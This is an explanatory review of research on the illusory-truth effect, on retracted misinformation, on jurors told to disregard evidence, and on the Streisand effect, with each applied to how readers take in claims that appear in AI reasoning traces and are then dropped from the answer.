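The students learned nothing new about capybaras from reading the sentence again. The usual explanation for the effect of repetition is *processing fluency*, which is how easy a statement feels to read and understand. Reading a statement once makes it easier to process the next time. The reader feels this ease, doesn't connect it with the earlier reading, and takes it as a sign that the statement is true.

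Believing a claim more because it is familiar is often sensible. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* points out that people tend to seek out trustworthy company and reliable news, so a statement they have seen or heard before is somewhat more likely to be true than one they haven't. This habit works badly for reasoning traces, because a model writes many claims there only to test them.

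Fluency can also change without repetition. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites experiments in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easy to read or the speech was easy to understand. A newer account, referential theory, holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, such as the Eiffel Tower and 1887. It is compatible with the fluency account, and both predict that people will believe a statement more if they have been exposed to it before.

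### How large the effect is

In the largest recent meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of a repeated statement is then higher than about 64% of ratings of new ones. So repetition increases belief modestly and seldom makes people believe a statement they doubted.

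The average was 0.17 for news headlines and 0.41 for ordinary statements such as trivia. Ye and colleagues suggest that people may read social media posts more cautiously, and that researchers have sometimes used headlines that were obviously true or false.

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) tested actual fake-news headlines from the 2016 American presidential election. According to *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, seeing a headline once made people more likely to think it accurate later, even when it was flagged as disputed by fact-checkers. Hassan and Barber add that this happened even when the headlines clashed with people's politics.

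Repetition can make a claim more believable without changing what people intend to do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people rated false anti-vaccine headlines as more accurate after seeing them several times than after seeing them once (2.56 against 2.18), but their intentions to get vaccinated did not change.

### When readers know better

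In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio and colleagues, 2015), repetition made statements seem truer even when participants had the knowledge to judge them. Researchers had long assumed that repetition works only on people who don't know the answer. In the paper's second experiment, which *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes, participants judged 176 statements. The statements were split in half in three ways: true or false, well known or obscure, and repeated from earlier in the session or new. One well-known truth was that the Pacific is the largest ocean, and one obscure falsehood was that Billy the Kid's last name was Garrett.

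Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of what goes on in a reader's head. Let K be the chance that the reader retrieves the relevant fact, F the chance that they rely on fluency, and G the chance that they guess "true" when they do neither. The probability of calling a false statement true is then

knowledge first: (1 − K) × F + (1 − K) × (1 − F) × G

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

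Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is 0.8, G is 0.5, and F is 0 for a new statement and 0.2 for a repeated one. Both models then predict a 10% chance that a person accepts a new falsehood. Repetition raises that chance to 12% in the model where knowledge comes first and to 28% in the one where fluency does.

The 2015 data favoured the model with fluency first, but recent work has made that less certain. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) adjusted both models, added some obviously implausible falsehoods, and found that the model with knowledge first fitted better. Repetition still increased belief in the implausible statements, but less than in plausible ones. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, ran three more experiments, whose results tended to favour Fazio and colleagues' model but could not rule out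 the alternative.

The dispute matters less for chatbots than it might seem, because the two formulas are identical when K is 0. People mostly ask a chatbot about things they don't already know, such as the year the Eiffel Tower opened.

### One mention does most of the work

A model may mention the same claim many times before dropping it. Hassan and Barber measured how belief grows with repetition. They showed Americans obscure but true trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked how interesting each item was. A week later, the participants rated how truthful the same items and some new ones were, from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The first experiment had 51 participants and the second had 57.

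| Times shown a week earlier | Average rating, first experiment | Average rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, showing a statement once added 0.62 points to its rating, and showing it another 26 times added only 0.61 more. They found that a logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line. So a summary that mentions a dropped claim once could produce much of the exposure effect of a raw trace that mentions it ten times.

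Traces seldom repeat a claim word for word, but this probably doesn't matter. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between exact repetitions and rewordings that kept the meaning. Timing may matter more, since the mentions in a trace can be seconds apart. Hassan and Barber expected repetitions to have more effect when they are spread out, and early results from their laboratory were consistent with this.

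They also describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback that more closely resembles a trace, because all the repetitions were in one text. Participants read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit scheme said one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Repetition increased belief in the claim, but it also made readers suspect that he was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. Readers are unlikely to suspect this of a model that repeats 1887 while checking the date, so repetition in a trace may not have this second effect.

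### A month later

In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) analysed data from 567 people, each tested repeatedly over a month. The participants first sorted trivia statements into topics such as geography and sport. They then rated some of those statements, mixed with new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). After a day, a week and a month, they rated a different mix of sorted and new statements.

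| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

Henderson and colleagues found that the effect was still statistically significant after a month but had shrunk by about four-fifths. Ye and colleagues found no steady decline across studies, but they mostly compared different experiments with different materials, so Henderson and colleagues' results are better evidence of how the effect changes over time.

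The effect doesn't depend on remembering the first encounter, so a user could read a rejected claim in a trace, forget the trace, and still find the claim familiar when they see it elsewhere a week later.

### Warnings and accuracy checks

The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement. In the pooled studies, the effect averaged 0.47 when people only read or listened and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each statement was. When they judged whether the statement was true, it averaged 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found the same contrast with news headlines.

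Someone who opens a trace to check the model's work is presumably already judging accuracy, so they should be fairly well protected. Those who watch the text scroll past while waiting for the answer are closer to the passive readers. The protection may not last, since Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it had worn off after about two days.

General warnings seem to do little. The effect was 0.34 when researchers told people beforehand that some statements might be false and 0.44 when they didn't, and the difference was not significant once the analysis controlled for other features of the studies. At least one experiment found that such a warning helps if it comes before the first reading. Still, a standing notice that a model's thinking may contain mistakes probably won't stop its rejected claims from gaining credibility.

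Signs that a particular statement is false work much better at reducing the illusory truth effect. The average effect with these signs was −0.18, meaning people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. This average covers several kinds of sign, including later corrections, which have their own literature. The kind most relevant to traces is a phrase of doubt such as "it is unlikely that", for which the average was −0.57. That figure is based on only seven results, and Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which the effect still occurred despite such a phrase.

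### The survey that spread conspiracy theories

An experiment on survey questions is closer to the case of a trace, because a question also mentions a claim without asserting it. *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?* describes a panel of 1,303 Americans on Mechanical Turk in August 2021. Most of them answered 12 questions about conspiracy theories in the final round. For the experimental group, four of these questions were new, four had been asked once, a week earlier, and four had been asked in all three previous rounds.

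Some people answered a standard question about whether they agreed with a claim, such as that Joe Biden was avoiding public appearances because he had dementia. Others chose between that claim and an ordinary explanation, such as that Biden wanted the media to cover his policies instead of him. Both groups could decline to take a side. About 21% endorsed a conspiracy theory they had not seen earlier in the survey. The table shows the change in endorsement from earlier exposure, in percentage points.

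| Question format | After one earlier exposure | After three earlier exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | +3.2 | +3.5 |
| Choose between two explanations | −1.7 (not significant) | +0.8 (not significant) |

The standard question asks people to judge the claim, which should have protected them. That protection may have worked at first and then worn off within the week. The choice format also seems to have taught people something, but they learned the ordinary explanation. Fewer of them said they were unsure, and about 3.5 percentage points more rejected the conspiracy theory.

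There is some doubt about the result, because the difference between the formats was significant after one exposure but not after three, and an earlier exploratory study, with fewer questions and an unusual measure of belief, found no effect of exposure. The experiment also didn't test traces. Still, it suggests that exposure increases belief in a claim more when the claim appears alone than when the reader also sees an alternative.

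### A claim that the model states and rejects

Suppose the model considers 1887 in the Eiffel Tower trace, mentioning it three or four times before settling on 1889. Based on the number of mentions alone, we would expect a sizeable exposure effect.

Several findings suggest the opposite. The trace offers an alternative, like the survey question that did no harm, and expresses doubt about the particular claim. It also first mentions the claim as a question, and Ye and colleagues note that repetition did not reliably make headlines more believable when they were phrased as questions. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people found a statement less true if they had earlier read a similarly worded statement that conflicted with it, so reading "1889" should make "1887" seem less true. Together these could cancel or reverse the effect of repetition, at least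 for someone who reads the whole passage. Someone who skims and notices only the tower and the first date would still be exposed to the repeated claim but would not see it rejected.

A claim is more likely to gain credibility if a trace mentions it and then drops it without comment. When the airline's chatbot notes its rival's lower fare, nothing in the trace counters the effect of repetition. A false rumour mentioned and dropped in the same way would gain just as much credibility.

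None of this amounts to a withdrawal effect. Take a trace that mentions a claim n times, and assume that its credibility rises with log(n + 1), the scale that Hassan and Barber used. Using natural logarithms and four mentions, the boost from repetition is:

after the trace alone: log 5 = 1.61

after the trace and an answer that leaves the claim out: log 5 = 1.61

after the trace and an answer that repeats the claim: log 6 = 1.79

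The first two readers have met the claim equally often, so the withdrawal effect is zero. The third reader gets a small extra boost when the answer repeats the claim, about a quarter of the boost from its first mention in the trace (0.18 against 0.69). Leaving the claim out therefore prevents that extra boost but does not raise belief. An experimenter might see a slight fall, because fluency fades while the second reader spends time on the answer. Giving the first group something unrelated to read for the same length of time would control for this.

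Noticing the omission could weaken or strengthen this effect. Henderson and colleagues explain that when the source of fluency is obvious, people may attribute the ease to repetition and stop treating it as a sign of truth. A reader who thinks "that was in the trace, but it isn't in the answer" has identified the source, so belief should fall. But a puzzled reader may scroll back to the trace and reread the claim, and that repetition, rather than the omission itself, would raise belief slightly.

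### Traces that are hard to read

Fluency also supports an opposing prediction, that a claim should feel less true in a disorganized raw trace than in a clear paragraph. A raw trace can be long and repetitive, and can return to earlier points. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, and that people are more inclined to believe whatever is easy to process.

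This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on repetition. Schmidt and Heck note that attempts to change fluency in other ways, such as varying the visual contrast of the text, have given mixed results. Readers may also find the trace hard to read but not the claim itself, since a sentence like "The tower opened in 1887" is easy to read wherever it appears.

The two predictions could both be right at different times. While someone is reading a difficult trace, the effort may make everything in it less believable. When they later see the claim in a plain sentence, they no longer have to work through the trace, but having read the claim before still makes the sentence easier to process. If so, an experiment that measured belief right after a difficult trace would find a smaller exposure effect than one that tested the claim on its own the next day.

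A hard-to-read trace does not by itself produce a withdrawal effect either, because people read the same trace whether or not the answer keeps the claim. But a short, polished answer after pages of hesitation could make the claims left behind in the trace feel even clumsier by contrast, which would lower belief in them. Forbidden information is supposed to have the opposite effect.

Researchers could test these ideas by putting the same claim in a well-organized trace and a disorganized one, then measuring belief immediately and a week later. They would need human readers, since AI models differ in how they respond to repetition. Bouleimen and colleagues had four AI models play social-media users who saw the same statement in five successive feeds. Like people, Gemma-3-4b-it rated repeated statements as truer; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also rated them as more important and more interesting; and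 GPT-5-nano did not rate them as any truer.

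## Claims that keep their influence after being withdrawn

People often keep reasoning from a claim after being told it is wrong. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. In most experiments, withdrawing a claim made people believe it less, but still more than people who had never seen it. The effect therefore doesn't show that withdrawing a claim strengthens it.

### The warehouse fire

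In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message implied that carelessly stored flammable liquids had caused the fire, and a later one retracted this. Participants then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and their answers still relied on the claim about the liquids. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, people keep relying on a retracted claim even when they clearly remember the correction and researchers have warned them that misinformation tends to persist.

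*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the usual version of the experiment, which has three groups. One group reads about the liquids and then the correction, another reads only about the liquids, and the last never reads about them. These groups match conditions C, D and A in the earlier example with invented numbers. Corrected readers typically rely on the claim about the liquids less than uncorrected readers, but often more than people who never read it. When both are true, the withdrawal effect is negative and the total effect is positive.

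*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* sets out two main explanations. In the first, the claim and its correction compete in memory, and sometimes only the claim comes to mind. In the second, readers build a mental model of the event, in which the liquids explain the explosions. The correction removes that cause and leaves a gap, and people seem to prefer a discredited explanation to none. *The continued influence effect and situation models* reports evidence for a version of the second explanation, in which readers don't fully update their mental model when they read the retraction.

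If gaps matter, a dropped claim should keep more influence when the model's answer offers nothing in its place. When a model considers 1887 for the Eiffel Tower and settles on 1889, the new date replaces the old one. But when a model asked who founded a firm mentions a surname in its trace, fails to confirm it, and replies that it doesn't know, that surname is the only candidate the reader has seen.

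Corrections seem to work better when they mention the claim they are correcting. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, which tracked readers' eye movements, a retracted claim had less influence when the text explicitly reminded readers of it. This result contradicts researchers' earlier worry that such reminders would make a false claim more believable by making it more familiar.

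*Did he or didn't he?* found only mixed evidence, across three experiments, that a retracted claim went on affecting people's impressions of a man named John. People read 27 statements about him, including that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and some later saw a retraction of that claim. The evidence was mixed even though the researchers had added a statement that fitted the affair, about John and his wife meeting a marriage therapist.

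### How much influence remains

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was small, with a correlation of −0.05 (about 0.1 standard deviations), and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

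Corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when the correction came late. They worked better when they were coherent, fit the audience's worldview, and came from whoever had spread the misinformation. When a model corrects a claim in its own trace, the correction comes from the same source as the claim, often within seconds, and both of these should help. But the trace may repeat the claim several times first, and users who trust the model will treat it as a credible source.

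Meta-analysts have disagreed about how to measure these effects. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025) defines two. The correction effect compares corrected people with people who saw only the misinformation, and is the withdrawal effect with the opposite sign. The persistence effect compares corrected people with people who saw neither the misinformation nor the correction, and is the same as the total effect. For misinformation about science, the correction effect was 0.39 standard deviations, so corrections lowered belief.

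Chan and Albarracin's original 2023 paper emphasised a "debunking effect" that combined correction and persistence, counting persistence as negative. The combined effect was 0.19 and not significant, and some readers concluded that corrections of scientific misinformation don't work. Butler and colleagues objected to pooling two different effects. If a false claim raises belief by 8 points and a correction then lowers it by 4, the correction has undone half the increase, but the combined score is zero because the 4 points of correction cancel the 4 points of persistence. Chan and Albarracin reply that only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so pooling let them use more of the data. That may be a fair reason for their purposes, but anyone asking whether a withdrawal raises or lowers belief needs the two figures separately.

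Both figures may also be too large. Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers who study corrections don't publish ineffective ones, and that researchers who study persistence leave out cases with little persistence.

### Jurors who hear too much

The closest older parallel to a dropped claim is inadmissible testimony in a jury trial. When a witness says something the law doesn't allow as evidence, the judge tells the jurors to disregard it. Like someone who has read a model's reasoning trace, the jurors already know the claim and can't unlearn it.

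*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors may have complied better when the judge gave a reason.

A newer set of experiments shows how much effect an instruction can have. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024), Americans listened to evidence about a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. The case was deliberately ambiguous. Some participants also heard about an illegally recorded phone call in which he admitted the theft. The percentages below are calculated from the odds in the paper.

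| What participants heard | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| No phone call | 56% |
| Phone call, no instruction | 94% |
| Phone call, plain instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Phone call, explanation that the recording violated his constitutional rights | 83% |
| Phone call, warning that ignoring it is hard and a request to make an effort | 75% |
| Phone call, 50 cents for giving the same verdict as most people who had not heard it | 75% |

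For the plain instruction, in percentage points:

exposure effect = 94 − 56 = +38

withdrawal effect = 82 − 94 = −12

total effect = 82 − 56 = +26

The instruction removed about a third of the confession's effect, and the best alternatives removed half. (Engel and colleagues recruited these groups in separate waves, so some of the differences could come from who took part.)

But a juror can be certain that a confession is genuine and still vote to acquit because the judge has ruled it inadmissible. The 12-point fall may therefore overstate how much the instruction changed what people thought had happened.

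The same distinction applies to a famous experiment from the University of Chicago's jury project in the 1950s, which Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) recount in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*. Mock jurors learned that a defendant had insurance, and those whom the judge told to disregard this awarded higher damages than those who heard it without any objection. The jurors presumably believed the defendant was insured in either case. So although the result has the form of a positive withdrawal effect, the instruction changed how much they used the fact, perhaps through reactance, rather than whether they thought it was true.

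### What an objection tells the jury

Jurors may also give evidence more weight because a lawyer tried to keep it out. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* (Wilson, Spellman and York, 2014) tested this by separating the objection from the interruption it causes. In the first experiment, 225 students watched part of a trial in which a man was accused of arranging the murder of his pregnant former lover. He let slip on the witness stand that he had tried to warn her. For three of the five groups, the tape then went blank for 30 seconds, and the experimenter either described a legal objection or said that part of the tape had been erased. The second experiment used a different trial and a shorter gap.

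| What happened | Guilty verdicts, first experiment | Guilty verdicts, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students never heard the testimony | 16% | – |
| They heard it without interruption | 42% | 55% |
| The judge upheld an objection and told them to disregard it | 22% | – |
| The judge overruled an objection | 51% | 63% |
| The tape had a gap with no objection | 24% | 49% |

In both experiments, an overruled objection produced significantly more guilty verdicts than a meaningless gap did. Compared with no interruption, the increase was 8 or 9 points, which was not significant in either experiment. Across their larger set of studies, Steblay and colleagues did find that evidence gained weight when a lawyer contested it and the judge then allowed it.

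That backfire happens when the evidence stays in, so it doesn't apply to most dropped claims. Among the Chinese chat services, the closest case is when Qwen or Baidu-Chat leaves a sensitive reply on the screen and adds a notice. When the judge upheld the objection, guilty verdicts were 20 points lower than when the testimony was uncontested, even though students knew the defence wanted the statement kept out.

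The gap in the tape is relevant to filters that erase text. When a reply vanishes behind a warning about inappropriate content, the user knows that somebody objected to it, whereas an ordinary error message may look like a technical fault, which is closer to the erased tape. If users react as the students did, the vanished text will influence them more after a warning than after an error message.

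Wilson and colleagues also asked the students how likely it was that the defendant had committed the crime, and found no differences between the groups. Most students thought he had done it, which left little room for a difference, but the result is another reason not to treat verdicts as a measure of belief.

### Unreliable evidence and illegal evidence

Judges exclude evidence for different reasons, and jurors care which reason it is. Kassin and Sommers showed this in 1997 with a man accused of killing his ex-wife and a neighbour. The case against him was weak except for an intercepted phone call in which he confessed. When the judge excluded the call because the recording was too poor to rely on, many mock jurors voted not guilty. When the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant, many more voted guilty. (Wilson and colleagues describe this result the wrong way round in one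 passage, but a later passage in the same paper has it right.)

This makes sense if jurors are trying to work out what happened, because a bad recording is a reason to doubt the confession and a missing warrant has no bearing on whether the man did it. The two rulings resemble two of the ways models drop claims. A date that a model checks and finds wrong is like the bad recording, while a rival's lower fare that an airline's chatbot leaves out because of a rule is like the call recorded without a warrant.

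In *Intentionally Biased*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) replicated the result and argued that people generally can ignore information but often don't want to. About 70% of participants in their first two studies thought using the information they were supposed to ignore would make their judgements more accurate. In another study, participants guessed how somebody else would answer a question. Learning the correct answer biased only those who had said beforehand that they would use it.

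Dietvorst and Simonsohn then had the judge explain what would follow if courts allowed searches without warrants, and guilty votes dropped among their 571 mock jurors. The explanation gave jurors no reason to think the confession was false, so it presumably changed what evidence they were willing to use, not what they believed. In the experiments by Engel and colleagues, however, telling people that the recording violated the defendant's rights worked no better than a plain instruction.

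Sandberg and colleagues looked for something stronger than an instruction to disregard evidence. In their case, about a shooting in a bar, the inadmissible evidence was the defendant's old conviction. In the first of two studies, 322 people read the case with some combination of four additions: a lawyer questioned why the prosecution had raised the conviction, the judge explained why old convictions are less relevant, jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence, or jurors wrote advice for future jurors. Only the combination of all four had a significant effect. But the researchers tested 15 effects without correcting for the number of tests, and at least one of 15 independent tests would be significant by chance about half the time.

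The second study, with 624 people, found these rates of guilty verdicts:

| Group | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| Never read about the conviction | 43.5% |
| Read about it, no objection | 44.7% |
| Told to disregard it | 46.5% |
| Told to disregard it, with all four additions | 37.2% |

The conviction made almost no difference in the first place (44.7% against 43.5%), so there was no influence for an instruction to remove. Sandberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that instructions to disregard evidence have failed yet again. Engel and colleagues had the same problem, since none of their five versions of evidence about earlier crimes significantly raised guilty verdicts. The benefit of the four additions is also uncertain, because it was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.049) and the four groups as a whole did not differ significantly.

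### A chatbot that corrects its own mistake

Experiments with chatbots have begun to measure both belief in a withdrawn claim and trust in the chatbot that made it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, and participants rated how much they believed it on a seven-point scale. They later received a correction from Drew, a web page, or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

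| Who made the correction | Average fall in belief | Trust in Drew afterwards (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 |

The falls in belief did not differ significantly, but people trusted Drew significantly more when it had corrected itself. One participant said that a chatbot willing to correct its own statements seemed more honest. Another, whose correction came from Dr. Kerry, suspected that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

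Everyone received a correction, so the experiment can't show how far belief would have fallen without one. Some of the drop could come from rating the same statement twice. There was also no group that never heard the false statement, so the experiment can't show whether the spinach claim kept some influence. Without an uncorrected group, it can't rule out that Drew lost some trust by correcting itself, only less than it lost from the other corrections. The groups were small too. Sen and Lee recruited 40 people for each, but their main tests cover only 102 people in total, and they don't explain the difference. Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that corrections work best when they come from the original source could still hold for chatbots, because a small advantage would be easy to miss in groups of this size.

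Drew gave the false claim as its answer, then explicitly retracted it and provided evidence against it. The closest match in current products is a GPT-6 reply that later contradicts itself. The result also applies to a reasoning trace in which the model points out its own error. It can't be extended to an answer that omits the claim without retracting it.

### Into a conspiracy theory and out again

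Openly correcting a claim can leave people believing it less than they did at the start. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with GPT-4o. In the first study, with 1,092 participants, the researchers used a version of the model without its safeguards and told it to argue for or against the theory.

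Among people who heard the case for the theory, belief rose by 13.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then told them that the model had misled them, and in a second conversation the AI rebutted every false claim from the first. Belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below where it started. These figures don't quite add up, presumably because they come from separate estimates. In a second study of 814 people, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points, fell by 14.6 and ended 3.2 below where it started.

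This looks like the reverse of continued influence. But the people who heard only the case against the theory make a useful comparison:

| | Heard the case for the theory, then the correction | Heard only the case against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, change from start | −5.8 | −12.1 | 6.3 |
| Second study, change from start | −3.2 | −12.9 | 9.7 |

People who had first heard the false arguments ended up more inclined to believe the theory than people who never heard them, so some of the influence may have survived the correction. But the two treatments differed, since the correction addressed the particular claims the model had made, while the other conversation argued against the theory in general. Costello and colleagues also measured belief straight after the correction, and in the fact-checking experiments by Ecker and colleagues, much of the benefit had faded within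 a week.

Of the claims a model drops, only those it checks and openly rejects resemble these false arguments. Even then, few reasoning traces would rebut a claim as thoroughly as a whole conversation devoted to rebutting it.

### Withdrawal without an announcement

In all these experiments, someone announced that the claim was withdrawn. An answer that leaves out a claim contains no such announcement, although the trace may already contain one. In the Eiffel Tower trace, for example, the model itself corrects the date 1887, so leaving the date out of the answer adds little to that correction.

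The situation is different when the model seems to accept a claim and then omits it without comment. A reader who doesn't notice the omission is like the students who heard the defendant's testimony with no objection. Under both explanations of continued influence, the claim should keep influencing that reader.

A reader who notices that a claim was left out has to guess why, whereas Kassin and Sommers told their jurors the reason. A reader who guesses wrong may keep believing a claim that was left out because it failed a check, or reject one that was left out because of a rule.

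None of this research, including the work on juries told to disregard evidence, covers claims that a model leaves out because they are unnecessary, such as the remark about the charm of Paris.

For the other cases, the jury experiments suggest a rough upper limit on how much influence an omission removes. A judge's direct instruction removed only about a third of the effect of a recorded confession. A confession is unusually powerful evidence, and weaker claims may lose their influence more easily. Still, an omission that nobody points out or explains should usually remove less influence than an instruction would, so a claim that gained credibility in the trace will probably keep most of that credibility.

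## The Streisand effect and its limits

Trying to suppress something can bring it a larger audience, which is known as the Streisand effect. The effect is on attention and access, and the larger audience may not believe what it finds. Most field studies of censorship don't measure whether it does.

The Streisand effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who in 2003 sued a photographer for $50 million over an aerial picture of her house in Malibu. The picture was part of a public archive of the Californian coast. According to *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015), people had downloaded it six times before she sued, and two of those downloads were by her lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, they had downloaded it more than 420,000 times. The lawsuit increased attention to the picture, not belief in a claim.

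*Exploring the Streisand Effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons why suppression backfires: censorship is interesting in itself, it offends people, and it suggests that the information is worth knowing. Only the third is close to a reason to believe the information, and it falls short because a false claim can also be worth knowing about.

### Why the famous cases mislead

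Lists of Streisand effects include only failed attempts at suppression. Suppose companies demand the removal of 1,000 web pages, and 990 are taken down with little notice while 10 cause an uproar. The public hears only about the 10 that backfired and may conclude that suppression rarely works, even though it worked 99% of the time.

Jansen and Martin also object that the famous cases have no control group and that the most successful censorship stays unknown. Their nearest examples are cases where censorship held for a long time. American officials denied for about 15 years that the CIA had plotted with the mafia to kill Fidel Castro. When a Senate committee confirmed the plot in 1975, just after Watergate, the public had little outrage left.

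Even careful research can lean towards conspicuous cases. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that library loans rose 12% for the 25 most frequently banned titles, each banned more than five times. The American Library Association counted 1,269 attempts to ban books in 2022, most of which never became national news. Loans rose more for titles that got a lot of attention on Twitter. The bans were also local, so readers could usually find the book elsewhere, and the researchers warn that their results don't show what a nationwide ban would do.

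### The day China blocked Instagram

China had long blocked Twitter and Facebook but left Instagram open until 29 September 2014, when the government suddenly cut it off during protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, used posts tagged with a location in mainland China to see who carried on. Their sample had an average of 6,368 Instagram users a day before the block and 3,376 after it:

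3,376 ÷ 6,368 = 53%

Anyone still posting needed a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around the block by routing traffic through a computer abroad. VPN Express rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the 6th. New Twitter accounts from China increased by more than 600% that day. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where there was no block, which suggests that the protests themselves weren't the cause.

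The newcomers weren't dissidents, and almost 80% of the first accounts they followed were in entertainment, the arts or sport. But by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked also rose, including pages about the Tiananmen crackdown that long-time VPN users had presumably already read.

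Hobbs and Roberts say that this was not a Streisand effect, although it is often cited as one. Instagram lost nearly half its users in China and attracted no new interest. People wanted their photographs back, and the tool they got to reach them also gave them access to everything else that was blocked. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect", and it requires neither anger at the censor nor curiosity about what the censor is hiding.

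### Free access that few students used

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group of them 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing censorship. Nearly half of this group never used the tools, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

Some of the students also received incentives to visit Western news outlets for four months. They kept reading after the incentives stopped, spending on average 435% more time on foreign news sites, and about 23% of the newly exposed students eventually paid to keep their access. Fear of punishment therefore doesn't seem to explain why the other students stayed away. Chen and Yang think those students had underestimated the value of the news.

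Unlike most of this research, the experiment also measured beliefs. Students who had both access and encouragement became more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of its government and more trusting of foreign news outlets. Their trust grew as they read those outlets, which makes it an effect of exposure. If being forbidden were enough to make news credible, the students should have trusted the outlets before reading them.

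The two Chinese studies are consistent. Instagram's users lost something they had been using the day before, whereas most of the students had probably grown up with the ban on *The New York Times* and never been in the habit of reading it, so they had nothing to miss.

### Europe's ban on Russian state media

On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The ban was sudden, highly publicised and easy to get round with a VPN, so it seemed like the kind of ban that could backfire.

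Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, analysed 677,780 tweets about the war from seven European countries, some inside the EU and some outside. They compared users who had been connected to the banned outlets, directly or through somebody else, with users who hadn't. In simplified form:

effect = (connected − unconnected, in the EU) − (connected − unconnected, outside the EU)

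Each term is the change in pro-Russian posting after the ban. Subtracting the second bracket removes anything that affected connected users everywhere, such as the progress of the war. Pro-Russian output fell by 21.7% among connected users in the EU. A simpler comparison of all EU users with all non-EU users gave a fall of 13.6%. Output also fell by 14.5% among people who had regularly posted pro-Russian material before the ban, so they did not make up for the loss.

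*Censorship to defend democracy*, an earlier version of the analysis by Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, scored tweets by how closely they resembled those of the Russian or Ukrainian government. It reported that the ban reduced pro-Russian slant by 63.1% among users who had interacted with the outlets and by 17.3% among others, but that the effect faded within days, partly because the most active suppliers of pro-Russian content produced more. The newer version classifies tweets with a language model and finds no evidence that suppliers made up for the ban in this way. Both versions cover only about two weeks after the ban, and the exact figures clearly depend on the method. Neither found that the ban increased pro-Russian posting overall.

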